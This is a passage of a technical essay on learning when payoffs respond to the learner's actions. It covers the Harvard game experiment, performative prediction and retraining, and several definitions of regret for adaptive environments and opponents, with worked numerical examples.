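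Twelve students played a version of the "Harvard game", the usual name for this kind of experiment. Each of the 800 rounds paid two cents or nothing. If a student had pressed the long-term button in n of the last ten rounds, that button paid with probability n/15 and the short-term button with probability n/15 + 1/3. On average, always pressing the long-term button earned $10.67 and always pressing the short-term one earned $5.33. The students averaged $7.72. Seven of them favoured the short-term button and three the long-term one, by margins too large to be chance.

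Pressing the long-term button lowers the chance of a reward by 1/3 in the current round and raises it by 1/15 in each of the next ten, or 2/3 in total. It is worth pressing for anyone who knows this and values later rewards more than half as much as immediate ones (μ above 0.5).

But the benefit is hard to see during play, because the long-term button appears to pay less. If someone presses at random, n is about 5, and the long-term button pays a third of the time while the short-term button pays two-thirds of the time. These rates are reversed when either button is pressed in every round. Pressing the long-term button more often doesn't correct the impression, because it raises the payoff of both buttons and the short-term one stays ahead.

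To find out what the students could have known, Sims and colleagues built a Bayesian learner, a program that updates the probabilities of competing explanations as evidence comes in. It allowed for any memory length from zero to ten rounds, and it had to work out which sequences of past choices led to the same payoffs. There are 1,024 possible sequences of ten choices. They ran the program on each student's record of choices and rewards. After 400 rounds, about half the students had evidence suggesting that always pressing the long-term button was the worst strategy available.

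The students had produced these records themselves, so a student who explored badly would have misleading evidence. Sims and colleagues therefore let the program make its own choices, and it also came to favour the short-term button. When the presses were random, the program needed more than 20,000 rounds, or nearly 24 hours of play, to learn which button was better.

This explains well why people without instructions do badly, and it fits the effect of memory length. In the simulations, cutting the memory from ten rounds to five made learning about a hundred times faster. But it is less convincing as a defence of everything people did. The strong hint in the money-machine experiment removed most of the learning problem, yet nine of the 12 people who got it still fell well short. With a memory of three choices, there were only eight possible histories and no randomness in the waits, but people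 still ended up about halfway to the greedy extreme.

The result also depends on what the program assumed at the start. It did not favour the simple idea that payoffs depend on how often one has pressed each button. People may well start with that idea, and Sims and colleagues accept that a learner with the right bias could do better than theirs. They also used a standard rule of thumb for exploration, because computing the best way to explore was infeasible.

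A simulated player explored better by repeating its last choice 75% of the time, and it learned the payoffs within roughly the 800 rounds the students had. Long runs let a player see what a button pays once its effects have built up, which random switching never does. But the students could not have known that runs would help, and a run on the long-term button looks like a mistake at first. Ordinary trial and error led them, and a careful statistical learner, to the same poor result, which matters more than whether their choices are called irrational.

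### Predictors that change what they predict

A company that keeps retraining a predictive model can get stuck in the same way. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) studies models whose predictions affect the outcomes they predict. A bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Navigation apps change the traffic they forecast. The usual response to these changes is to collect new data, retrain the model, and repeat.

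The notation is compact. A model has parameters θ (the numbers that training adjusts), and using it produces a distribution of data D(θ). The loss measures how bad the model's predictions are on a given set of data. Perdomo and colleagues define the performative risk of a model as its expected loss on the data that the model itself produces. Two kinds of model then matter:

- A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that it produces. Retraining it returns the same model.
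- An optimal model has the lowest performative risk, with each model judged on its own data.

In the caviar example, the greedy share of 0.6 is a stable point. Given the tastes this diet has produced, no change would improve the next meal. The optimal share of 0.3 isn't stable, because the tastes it produces make caviar look better.

A simplified version of an example in *Performative Prediction* shows how the stable point and the best point can differ. A forecaster predicts whether a coin will land heads, and the loss is the squared error. The chance of heads is 70%, plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 70% makes the chance 74%. Retraining then raises the forecast to 74%, which makes the chance 74.8%, and further retraining brings the forecast towards 75%. A forecast of 75% makes the chance 75%, so it is both stable and correct. Its expected loss is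 0.1875.

The optimal forecast is 83.3%. It makes the true chance 76.7%, so it is wrong by more than six points, but its expected loss is only 0.1833 because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. A bank could reduce its prediction error in much the same way by charging doubtful borrowers so much that they were sure to default. "Optimal" here means only that the forecast has the lowest expected loss, which may not be what the bank or anyone else wants.

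### Retraining towards the worst model

The stable forecast in the coin example is nearly as good as the optimal one, but this is not true in general. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove that a stable model can be the worst model available, by an arbitrarily large margin.

Their example needs only one parameter θ, which can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Using the model produces data z = εθ, so ε is the strength of the response. The loss is

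−βθz + (γ/2)θ²

with β and γ positive. Substituting εθ for z gives the performative risk, (γ/2 − βε)θ². Retraining doesn't make that substitution. It treats z as fixed and chooses the θ with the lowest loss, which is βz/γ. Each retraining therefore replaces θ with (βε/γ)θ.

When γ = β = 1 and ε = 0.75, the risk is −0.25θ², which is lowest at the two ends of the range and highest at zero. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75. A model that starts at θ = 1, one of the two best values, moves to 0.75, then 0.56, then 0.42, and converges to zero, the worst value.

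Each retraining looks like an improvement. At θ = 1, the data are at z = 0.75 and the loss is −0.25. On those data, θ = 0.75 would have a lower loss, about −0.28. But once the company switches to θ = 0.75, z falls to 0.56 and the loss rises to −0.14. The model is now out of date for the new data, so the company retrains again.

This is the error that μ measures in the caviar equation. Retraining accounts for the direct effect of changing θ but ignores its effect through the data. In this example, giving that second effect a weight above one-third would make θ reverse direction and move towards the end of the range.

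A stronger response can improve the outcome. When ε is below 0.5, the best value of θ is zero, and retraining finds it. When ε is between 0.5 and 1, retraining misses the best value. When ε is above 1, retraining pushes θ outwards to the end of the range, which is the best value.

### When stable and optimal models are close

Retraining is safer when the data respond weakly and the loss has a suitable shape. Perdomo and colleagues give conditions in terms of four numbers:

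- ε limits how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. It measures distance between two sets of data by the average distance one would have to move the points to turn one set into the other.
- γ is the least curvature of the loss, or how sharply it rises as the parameters move away from their best value.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change.
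- L limits how much the loss itself changes when the data move by one unit.

If ε is below γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Changing the current model by some amount moves the data by at most ε times that amount, which moves the best model for those data by at most εβ/γ times that amount. The factor εβ/γ is less than 1 when ε is below γ/β, so successive models get closer together.

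They also prove that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one. With L = γ = 1 and ε = 0.05, the distance is at most 0.1. In the example where retraining finds the worst model, L is 1 and the bound is 1.5. The true distance is 1, so the bound holds, but it isn't useful because no two models on the same side of zero could be 1.5 apart.

Miller and colleagues found a second threshold at half the first. If ε is at most γ/2β, and a further condition holds, the performative risk is convex, so a method that keeps moving downhill will reach the lowest point. The condition is roughly that the data produced by a blend of two models are no worse than a blend of the data from each. Between γ/2β and γ/β, retraining is sure to converge but may converge to the worst model, so a company can't tell whether it has the best model or the worst by checking only that the model has stopped changing.

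The stable model need not be optimal even when the risk is convex, as the coin example shows. To find the optimal model, Miller and colleagues suggest estimating how the data respond to the model, then minimising the loss with that response included. This is like learning how quickly one tires of caviar before choosing a diet.

There may also be no stable model for retraining to settle on. Suppose a school gives extra help to a student whose predicted chance of graduating is below 50%, and that this student graduates with help and fails without it. The model predicts failure, the school helps, and the student graduates. The retrained model predicts success for the next such student, who gets no help and fails. The predictions alternate between 0 and 1 for ever and are wrong every time. Perdomo and colleagues use an abstract version of this example to show that a stable model need not exist.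 *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such jumps in outcome are common in practice, because people often act on a prediction only when it crosses a threshold.

The optimal prediction in this case is exactly 50%, which has a squared error of 0.25, but the student then gets no help and fails. A prediction of 49% has a slightly higher error, 0.26, and the student graduates.

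*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) examines what retraining does when the response is too strong for these theorems to apply. It considers a video service that predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes the ones with high predictions, which raises their watch time. Suppose a video's quality contributes 1 minute of watch time and promotion adds twice the prediction. Starting from 0, retraining gives predictions of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on without limit.

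A penalty on large predictions can stop this. In Hardt's model, a penalty of strength δ divides each new prediction by 1 + δ. With δ = 3, the predictions settle at 0.5 minutes for this video and 1 minute for a video of twice the quality. Both figures are far too low, since people will watch the first video for 2 minutes, but the ratio is right. Hardt proves that retraining recovers such ratios however strong the response is, provided the penalty is large enough and the response is the same for all videos.

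If some videos respond more strongly to promotion than others, the ratios can be wrong. With the same penalty, a video of quality 1 whose watch time rises by three times the prediction settles at 1 minute. A video of quality 1.5 whose watch time rises only by the amount of the prediction settles at 0.5 minutes, so the service ranks the worse video first. Hardt's theorem also concerns where retraining ends up, and doesn't establish whether another model would have served the company better.

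All of these results are theoretical and use simulated responses. In their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) say they know of no work that has recorded a real population's response to a range of deployed models. Doing so would be expensive and sometimes unethical. The theorems describe what happens at a given ε, but nobody knows the value of ε for most real systems.

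### Regret when the model shapes the data

In *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) measure how much a company loses over time by using worse models than it could have. To calculate this performative regret, they take the risk of each model the company uses, subtract the lowest risk that any model has, and add up the differences. A model's risk is its loss on the data that results from using it, so the comparison accounts for how the population responds.

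A method that converges to a stable model has linear performative regret unless that model is also optimal. As the models settle, the gap between their risk and the lowest achievable risk stops shrinking, and it adds to regret every round. In the example where retraining goes from the best model to the worst, the gap approaches 0.25 per round, and regret is about 249 after 1,000 rounds. In the coin example, regret is about 4 because the gap is only 0.0042. Regret is linear in both cases, so the growth rate alone doesn't show whether it is large enough to matter.

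A measure that held the data fixed would not detect the loss. No other model does better on the data that a stable model produces, so the company's regret would appear to be zero. The greedy policy that keeps playing F instead of alternating with S looks faultless for the same reason.

To get sublinear regret, a company has to try models that look worse on its current data. Jagadeesan and colleagues reduce the regret from these trials by using more of the information each one provides. In an ordinary bandit problem, the learner sees only the payoff of the action it took. Here the company sees the data and can calculate how any other model would have done on them. It is uncertain only about how the data would shift, and ε and L bound that uncertainty.

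Suppose retraining has reached θ = 0 in the earlier example. On the current data, θ = 1 would have a loss of 0.5, compared with 0 for the model in use. But changing to θ = 1 could move the data by up to 0.75, which could change the loss by up to 0.75 in either direction. Its true risk is therefore between −0.25 and 1.25. The model might be better than the current one, so a careful learner shouldn't rule it out. In fact, its true risk is −0.25. If the lower bound were above 0, the company could reject the model without trying it.

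Their algorithm uses bounds of this kind to decide what to try. Apart from logarithmic factors, its regret over T rounds grows no faster than

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) · (Lε)^(d/(d+2))

where d measures how many different near-optimal models there are to search through. With d = 1 the second term grows like T^(2/3). If the data don't respond at all, ε is zero and only √T remains. The guarantee doesn't require the risk to be convex, so it covers cases in which moving downhill could end in the wrong valley. The price is more exploration, and it rises quickly with d.

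### Populations that respond slowly

So far the data have depended only on the model currently in use, as if the whole population adjusted at once. Drivers may adjust to a new navigation app within hours, but loan applicants can take years to learn what a bank's model rewards. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the next round's data depend on both the new model and the previous data. In one version, a fixed fraction of the population responds to the current model in each round and the rest stay as they were. In another, some groups react to the current model and others to models from several rounds ago, because they learn about changes late.

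Retraining can still converge, but under stricter conditions. In one of their examples, the model predicts a single number θ, and the outcome is 1 plus ε times the previous outcome plus ε times θ. Each retraining sets θ to the latest outcome, so each round replaces θ with 1 + 2εθ. The predictions settle at 5 when ε = 0.4 but grow without limit when ε = 0.6, although the condition for populations that respond immediately would allow any ε below 1.

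One remedy is to retrain only after the population has settled in response to the current model. Brown and colleagues prove that this also converges under similar conditions. It takes more rounds than retraining every time, but it can need fewer retrainings, which helps if training is expensive. In the example with ε = 0.6, the predictions still grow without limit. Brown and colleagues also show that the points where retraining settles are close to the optimal ones if the loss is well behaved and the population's response is weak.

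Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, though, that "optimal" here refers only to the best single model in the long run, after the population has fully adjusted to it, and not to the best sequence of models. By this standard, playing F in every round would be optimal, because the comparison would leave out alternating between F and S.

A slow response also makes good models harder to recognise. Suppose the company stuck at θ = 0 tries θ = 1, and the data move a tenth of the remaining distance towards their new level in each round. The loss is 0.425 in the first round, compared with 0 for the old model. It stays above zero for ten rounds, and the company needs 26 rounds to recover its early losses. After that it gains almost 0.25 a round. If the company ran only a five-round trial, it would reject the best model available, much as a player of the Harvard game would be put off the long-term button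 after a few presses.

A company with an accurate simulation of its population could run the trial in the simulation. A company that has to learn from real borrowers may need years to try each model, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution to that problem.

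## Three definitions of regret and what each leaves out

When payoffs respond to the learner, a definition of regret must specify which alternatives to include and whether the environment responds to the alternative or to what the learner actually did.

Let aₜ be the action in round t, and let uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) be the payoff in that round, which may depend on every action so far. Over T rounds the learner's total is U = Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ). Researchers use three main definitions, taking expected values where chance is involved:

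- External regret is the largest value, over all actions y, of Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, y) − U. The alternative plays y in every round, but each payoff still depends on the learner's own past actions.
- Constant-action policy regret is the largest value, over all actions y, of Σ uₜ(y, …, y) − U. The alternative again plays y in every round, and now the environment responds to y.
- Complete policy regret is the largest value, over all sequences y₁, …, y_T, of Σ uₜ(y₁, …, yₜ) − U. The alternative can be any schedule, and the environment responds to that schedule.

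If payoffs don't depend on past actions, external regret and constant-action policy regret are the same. They come apart in the example of F, which pays 1 after a rest and 0.5 on a repeat, and S, which always pays 0.4. Over 100 rounds the figures are:

| Policy | Total payoff | External regret | Constant-action policy regret | Complete policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F every round (greedy) | 50.5 | 0 | 0 | 19.6 |
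| F and S in turn | 70 | 5 | −19.5 | 0.1 |
| S every round | 40 | 60 | 10.5 | 30.1 |

Greedy play has no external regret because S would have given a lower reward than F in every round. It has no constant-action policy regret because always playing F is the best constant policy. Only complete policy regret shows the loss. The best possible total reward is 70.1, which is 19.6 more than greedy play gets.

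Alternation has an external regret of 5 because it plays S in 50 rounds, and in each of them F would have given a reward of 0.5 instead of 0.4. This calculation leaves out the effect on the next round, in which F would then have given 0.5 instead of 1. Alternation's constant-action policy regret is −19.5 because its total reward is 19.5 higher than that of the best constant policy. A negative value may mean that the comparison is too easy, but a learner designed to reduce regret to zero has no incentive to improve beyond that point.

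The last row shows how unrealistic the external comparison can be. A learner that always plays S keeps F rested, so the alternative "play F instead" scores 1 in every round, or 100 in total, even though no sequence of actions earns more than 70.1.

### Why low external regret rules out the good schedule

In this example, playing S right after F adds 0.1 to the external regret against always playing F, and playing S when F is rested adds 0.6. Playing F adds nothing. A learner with sublinear external regret therefore has to play S in a share of rounds that tends to zero, and its average payoff falls to 0.5.

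This affects EXP3, a standard bandit method that picks actions at random and shifts probability towards those that have given high payoffs. With two actions, its external regret over T rounds is at most about 3.1√T, even when payoffs depend on its past choices. Over a million rounds that is about 3,100, so EXP3 can play S at most about 31,000 times on average, or 3% of the time. The best schedule plays S in almost half of all rounds. EXP3's guarantee therefore limits its average payoff to about 0.51, although 0.7 is available.

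The same happens for other payoffs. If F pays r after a rest and r − d on a repeat, and S pays c, each S that follows an F adds r − d − c to the external regret. Greedy play repeats F and earns less than alternation when c lies between r − 2d and r − d. Throughout that range r − d − c is positive, so greedy play has zero external regret and alternation has linear external regret.

### A comparison with something that could not happen

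In a 2012 paper arguing for policy regret, Arora and colleagues explain that external regret compares the learner with an alternative in which it plays different actions but the environment still reacts to its real ones. Nobody could carry out that alternative, so it is unclear why a learner should want to match it.

It also lets a learner keep its regret low by making the alternatives worse. Suppose one action reduces the reward of every action to zero in the following round. A learner that plays this action in every round gets no reward after the first, but no other action would have given any reward in those later rounds either. Its external regret therefore never exceeds what it could have gained in round one.

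Policy regret removes this trick, but Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can keep even constant-action policy regret sublinear in every environment. Suppose a learner's first action is y with probability p. Every action gives the same reward in round one. From round two, every action gives a reward of 0 if the first action was y and 1 otherwise. Over T rounds, the learner's expected regret compared with always playing a different action is p(T − 1). With two actions, any learner must start with one of them with probability at least 1/2, so setting y to that action makes the expected regret at least 49.5 over 100 rounds.

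External regret is zero here because the learner's choices after round one make no difference. Neither figure is a good measure of the learner's skill, because the learner had no information when it made the one choice that mattered and could not undo that choice later. A music service would be in the same position if a listener cancelled their subscription after one bad song.

A learner can also do badly when its actions have no permanent effects. Arora and colleagues describe an environment that runs the same calculations as EXP3 and sets each action's loss equal to the probability those calculations currently give it. EXP3 drifts towards choosing evenly among the actions, and with two actions it then loses about half a unit per round. A learner that always played one action would do much better, because the calculations would soon give that action a low probability, and so a low loss.

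### What batching can and cannot do

Low policy regret becomes possible if the payoff depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. For this case, Arora and colleagues show how to adapt any bandit algorithm that has low external regret. The learner divides the rounds into batches of length τ, with τ greater than m. The algorithm picks one action per batch, the learner plays it τ times, and the algorithm receives only the average payoff, as if the batch were a single round.

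By the time a batch is m rounds old, the environment has forgotten everything before it. The rest of the batch therefore shows what the action pays when the learner repeats it for good, which is just what constant-action policy regret requires. If the original algorithm has regret R(J) over J rounds, the batched version has constant-action policy regret of at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

The first term is the original regret, with each batch counting as τ rounds. The second allows for the m rounds at the start of each batch when the environment is still responding to the previous action. The third covers any rounds left over at the end.

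Longer batches waste fewer rounds on the effects of earlier actions but give the algorithm fewer chances to learn. For EXP3, the best batch length grows like T^(1/3), and regret then grows like T^(2/3). With two actions, m = 1 and a million rounds, batches of 100 give a regret bound of about 31,000 + 10,000 + 100, or 0.04 per round. With a billion rounds and batches of 1,000, the bound falls to 0.004 per round.

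Arora and colleagues left open whether a cleverer method could do better. Feng and Loh (2018), in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*, proved that none can improve on the T^(2/3) rate by more than logarithmic factors, even if the learner sees what every action would have paid in the current round. Their environment bases each round's loss on the previous round's action and adds a charge for switching. Seeing the current alternatives then reveals nothing about how good they are, because their quality only shows a round later. To learn about an action, the learner has to pay to switch to it. (The result concerns the growth rate. Their explicit lower bound is T^(2/3)/(500 log₂ T), which comes to about 1 after a million rounds.)

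Batching doesn't help with the problem of F and S. Over a batch of 100 rounds, F averages just over 0.5 and S averages 0.4, so the algorithm learns to choose F every time. As the theorem guarantees, it matches the best constant action, which here is the greedy policy. The averages don't reflect the gain from resting F, because each batch contains only one action.

A wider set of alternatives helps only a little. Arora and colleagues extend the method to compete with sequences that switch actions at most s times, which adds roughly τ regret per switch. Alternation switches after every round, so over a million rounds with batches of 100, the extra term would be about 100 million, far more than the total payoff available. They also consider alternatives that replace each action with another by a fixed rule, such as "S wherever I played F". If the learner has only played F, any such rule gives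 another constant sequence.

### When the two kinds of regret conflict

One might expect that low policy regret, as the more meaningful goal, would bring low external regret with it. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, show that it can do the opposite. Their example has two actions, which can be called K (keep) and G (grab). If the learner played K in both of the last two rounds, K pays ½ and G pays 1. Otherwise both pay 0. Over 100 rounds:

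| Policy | Total payoff | External regret | Constant-action policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| K every round | 49 | 49 | 0 |
| G every round | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| K, K, G repeated | 33 | 0 | 16 |

Each G that follows a run of Ks gives ½ more reward than K would have, but the next two rounds then give nothing instead of ½ each, so the total reward falls by ½. A learner with low policy regret must therefore play G rarely. But if it plays K nearly all the time, G would have given ½ more in nearly every round, so external regret grows by about ½ per round. Any learner with sublinear regret of one kind thus has linear regret of the other.

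The third row corrects the published proof's claim that a learner with low external regret must earn almost nothing. Repeating K, K, G has zero external regret and earns a third of a unit per round. The theorem still holds, because this is a sixth of a unit per round less than always playing K. The version in the main text, which treats the two actions alike, fails because a learner can alternate between playing one action twice and the other twice, earning ½ per round with no regret of either kind. The example above follows the version in the appendix, where only runs of K earn anything.

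Policy regret is the better guide here. Always playing K comes within ½ of the best possible total. External regret compares it with grabbing 1 in every round, but a grab would no longer yield 1 after the first time. As with F and S, external regret favours the action that looks good now over the one that keeps later payoffs high.

Arora and colleagues argue that this conflict need not arise when the "environment" is another player trying to do well. They call a learning algorithm stable if changing the last m actions it has observed barely changes its next choice. EXP3 is stable, and so is multiplicative weights, a related method for learners that see every action's payoff. When two stable learners play each other, each one's policy regret is at most its external regret plus a term for how far the opponent's choices could have shifted. Both terms grow like √T for a fixed m. External regret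 is calculated as if the opponent's choices would stay the same, which is nearly true here because the opponent barely reacts to a short deviation.

The result is weaker than it sounds because it uses a different definition of policy regret for this setting. The alternative now switches to a constant action only for the last m rounds before each payoff and leaves the earlier history unchanged. This makes no difference if payoffs depend only on the last m rounds. But a stable learner can have a long memory and move slowly. A rival firm that hardly reacts to ten days of lower prices may behave differently after a year of them, and a comparison with m = 10 would miss that.

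In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) argue that the stability assumption limits how far opponents can adapt, and that constant actions are too weak an alternative to compare against. Their main example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any single round by defecting, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two learners with low external regret end up defecting and get 0.2 each per round. Two players who start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move ("tit-for-tat") get 0.6 each, but their external regret grows linearly with the number of rounds, because defecting against a cooperator always scores higher in that round.

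Liu and colleagues compare the learner with strategies that react to the history of play and may change over time, and they let the opponents react too. Tit-for-tat has sublinear regret by this measure. It also has sublinear constant-action policy regret, because the payoff from always defecting against tit-for-tat would soon fall to 0.2. The richer comparison matters when the best reply is a pattern of actions. It also makes low regret harder to achieve, and Liu and colleagues prove that regret is linear in the worst case unless they limit the players' memories and how much the alternative strategy can change.

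### Competing with every schedule

Complete policy regret gives the right answer for F and S, but it is too demanding for environments that change arbitrarily. In an example from Malik and colleagues, a coin toss in each round decides which of two actions earns 1 and which earns 0. The best sequence in hindsight earns 1 every round, while any learner earns ½ on average. The learner's complete policy regret is therefore linear, but only because it can't predict coin tosses. For this reason, Malik and colleagues require payoffs to follow a rule that stays the same over time.

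Even a fixed rule with a short memory can be too hard to learn. In another of their examples, action 1 pays only if the previous m − 1 actions match a secret code, and nothing else ever pays. With a code of 20 actions and two options for each, there are 1,048,576 possible codes. A learner that knew the code could collect a payoff at least once every 21 rounds, but one that doesn't know it gets no hint that it is getting warmer. Finding the code takes on the order of 2ᵐ rounds. (Constant-action policy regret stays at zero throughout, unless the code happens to repeat a single action, because no constant sequence earns anything.)

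Tallying bandits avoid this problem because the order of past plays doesn't matter. An action's payoff depends only on how many times the learner has played it in the last m rounds, including the current one. With K actions, the learner has only mK payoffs to find out. F and S fit this description with m = 2. F yields 1 at a count of one and 0.5 at a count of two, and S yields 0.4 at either.

Papers count memory differently, so their bounds are easy to misread. Malik and colleagues include the current round in m, so payoffs that ignore the past have a memory of 1. Feng and Loh, like the 2012 paper on policy regret, exclude the current round, so those payoffs have a memory of 0, and F and S have a memory of 1. The 2018 paper on repeated games uses both conventions.

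Without noise, a tallying bandit is easy to learn. The learner plays each action m times in a row, which reveals every number, and then follows the best schedule. For F and S, the learner plays F, F, S, S, then alternates, and ends with F, F. The total over 100 rounds is 69.6, which is 0.5 short of the best possible. In general, the complete policy regret of this method is at most (m + 1)K for any number of rounds.

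With noisy payoffs, the learner needs many observations of each number and must collect them without wasting too many rounds. Malik and colleagues start from the fact that some repeating cycle of √T actions is nearly as good as the best sequence. With just two actions and 10,000 rounds, there are 2¹⁰⁰ such cycles, too many to test one by one. But the payoff of every cycle depends on the same mK numbers, so trying a few cycles gives information about all the others.

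For each action and count, their algorithm picks the surviving cycle in which that combination occurs most often. It plays the cycle for a while without recording payoffs, so that the effects of earlier choices wear off, then plays it again and records them. It uses these payoffs to estimate the value of every surviving cycle, discards those that are clearly worse, and repeats the process with more data.

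Ignoring logarithmic factors, the complete policy regret is at most mK√T with high probability, and no algorithm can guarantee better than √(mKT). The upper bound grows more slowly with T than the T^(2/3) of batching, even though it is measured against a much stronger set of alternatives. This improvement depends on the tally structure, whereas batching works for any payoffs with a bounded memory.

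The algorithm isn't practical, though. It requires m as an input and has to track an enormous number of cycles. The constants are also large. Even for a problem as small as F and S, it takes several billion rounds for the guaranteed regret to drop below one unit per round, which is the most a learner could lose. Malik and colleagues sketch a version for unknown m and leave efficient computation as an open problem.

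They use another example to argue that weaker kinds of regret can hide a large loss. There are two actions, and each costs 1 if the learner also played it in the previous round and nothing otherwise. Repeating either action for T rounds costs T − 1 in total, while alternating costs nothing. They write that a learner that repeats one action has zero constant-action policy regret and zero external regret.

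The claim about policy regret is correct, since both constant sequences incur the same loss. The claim about external regret contradicts the paper's own formula, which keeps the learner's past actions fixed. After a round of action 1, playing action 2 would have incurred no loss, so external regret is T − 1 and does capture the loss. The two actions are identical, and a greedy learner that knew the losses would alternate anyway. External regret and constant-action policy regret both fail for F and S, because the favourite there still yields more than the alternative even after repeated use has lowered its reward.

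### Is this just a Markov decision process?

Someone who knows reinforcement learning may object that none of this needs a special kind of regret. In a Markov decision process, the payoff and the next state depend only on the current state and action. F and S form such a process with two states, "F is rested" and "F is tired". Regret is then normally measured against the best rule for choosing an action in each state. Here that rule is to alternate, playing F when it is rested and S when it is tired.

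The objection is largely right. Malik and colleagues say that minimising complete policy regret is equivalent to maximising total reward, the usual aim in reinforcement learning. External regret gives the wrong answer for F and S because it leaves out the state, and including the state gives the right one. When the problem is small and the learner can see the state, complete policy regret is little more than another name for that usual aim.

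But calling a problem a Markov decision process doesn't make it easy to learn. If the state is the list of the last m actions, the number of states grows exponentially with m, and so does the regret of general-purpose methods. Five actions and a memory of eight rounds give 390,625 histories, while a tallying bandit of the same size has only 40 numbers to learn. The hard part is finding structure of this kind, which the theory of Markov decision processes doesn't automatically provide.

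Calling the environment a Markov decision process also doesn't help with permanent effects. The environment where a bad first action lowers rewards forever is a Markov decision process with a few states, and every learner can still have linear regret in it. In a tallying bandit, by contrast, the learner can get from any state to any other within m rounds, so it can always undo a mistake.

A single action can permanently change how an opponent behaves, even if the opponent has a short memory. For example, a business partner might cooperate only if both sides cooperated in the previous round. One defection then ends the cooperation for good, because in every later round the partner remembers their own refusal. Blocki, Datta and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games*, point out that an opponent who remembers only the last k rounds can use actions as reminders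 of much older events. They conclude that such a limit neither really bounds the opponent's memory nor makes low regret possible.

They propose a compromise called k-adaptive regret, which divides the game into short windows. Within each window, the imagined opponent responds to the alternative strategy, but at the start of the next window it goes back to the real history. When k is zero the opponent doesn't respond at all, as in external regret, and when k is unlimited it responds throughout, as in policy regret. The motivating case is a hospital that audits how temporary staff use patient records. Each employee adapts to the audits for a few months and then leaves, and the replacement starts afresh, so each window corresponds to one employee's stay. The windows would be arbitrary for a listener who stays with one service for years. When the hospital can't see everything that staff do, no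 efficient algorithm exists for even this compromise unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

### Opponents that respond to a whole policy

Recent work combines changing states with an opponent who responds to the learner. In a Markov game, two players' actions jointly determine the payoffs and the next state. In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) study games that repeat in episodes. The learner chooses a policy for each episode, and the opponent responds to that policy and earlier ones. In one of their examples, a government sets taxes and citizens move to places with better rates.

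If the opponent never forgets, linear policy regret is again unavoidable in the worst case. If the opponent's memory is short but its response rule can change from one episode to the next, the number of episodes the learner needs may grow exponentially with episode length. Even with a short memory and a fixed response rule, the opponent could respond to each deterministic policy in an unrelated way, so the learner might have to try them all. With two actions, five states and four steps per episode, there are 2²⁰ such policies, a little over a million.

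Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore assume that the opponent is "consistent". If two policies prescribe the same action in a given state at a given step, the opponent must respond to both in the same way there. If the opponent responds only to the current policy, the learner then has 40 responses to learn instead of about a million, and policy regret grows like √T. For opponents with longer memories, they prove a similar rate using a method that rarely changes policy, because each change disturbs the opponent. That bound gets worse if some states are hard to reach.

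Their claim that consistency is natural for a self-interested opponent is doubtful. A citizen deciding whether to move this year will also care about next year's tax rates. Two tax policies that are the same this year but differ next year could therefore reasonably lead to different decisions, which the consistency assumption rules out. They do allow for approximate consistency, but this adds a regret term that grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

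Later results extend the √T rate to larger problems. *Policy-Regret Minimization in Markov Games with Function Approximation* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2025) proves it for a wide class of games with too many states to list, provided that the learner can infer enough about some policies from what it observes of others. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) proves it for games in which the learner can't see the state. For example, a self-driving car sees how other drivers move but not what they intend.

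Arora's algorithm keeps a set of models that fit the data so far. It picks the model and policy with the highest predicted reward, then keeps using that policy for a long stretch so that the opponent has time to settle. It ends the stretch early if the observations contradict the model. The paper also proves a lower bound on regret that grows like √T, which holds even if the state is visible and the opponent doesn't react to the learner. A hidden state and a responsive opponent therefore don't make regret grow at a faster rate.

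That holds only under strong conditions. The opponent's response must change smoothly as the learner's policy changes, and a short run of observations must reveal enough about the hidden state. The opponent must also forget, either completely after a fixed number of episodes or at a steady rate. A driver who gives way only when a car's behaviour crosses some threshold would break the smoothness condition.

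All three papers share a further limitation with constant-action policy regret, because they compare the learner with the best single policy, repeated in every episode. A policy can include a schedule within an episode, such as an evening's playlist that rests the listener's favourite song. But if the listener is still tired of tonight's playlist tomorrow, alternating between two playlists may be better than repeating either one. This is the problem of F and S with evenings in place of rounds. The policy regret in these papers would not include the loss from repeating one playlist. Performative regret has the same limitation, since it compares a company with the best single model.

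### Measuring regret in practice

These theorems bound regret without anyone having to measure it. Measuring it for a real system requires knowing what the environment would have done under the alternative. *Where Should Learning Live?* (2026), a paper on AI systems that adapt through text, parameter changes, or both, defines policy regret by rerunning everything that depends on the system's choices, including which tasks come up and how users respond. It notes that this defines the comparison but doesn't provide a way to evaluate it. A music service can't replay last year with the same listeners and a different schedule, so it needs experiments or a model of how listeners respond, and the regret figure is only as reliable as those.

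When outcomes are random, regret also depends on whether a service is compared with the best expected total or the best total in hindsight. Suppose a coin toss decides in advance which of two songs a listener will always finish, and the listener will never finish the other. A service picks one and plays it 100 times, without learning from the result. Either song has an expected total of 50, so the service has no regret against the best expected total. But the better song in hindsight always scores 100, so the service's expected regret against that song is 50. *Where Should Learning Live?* warns that the two comparisons differ, and a reported figure means little unless it is clear which one the calculation used.

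Every definition also takes the payoff as given, whether or not it is the goal.

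## When the measured payoff is only a proxy

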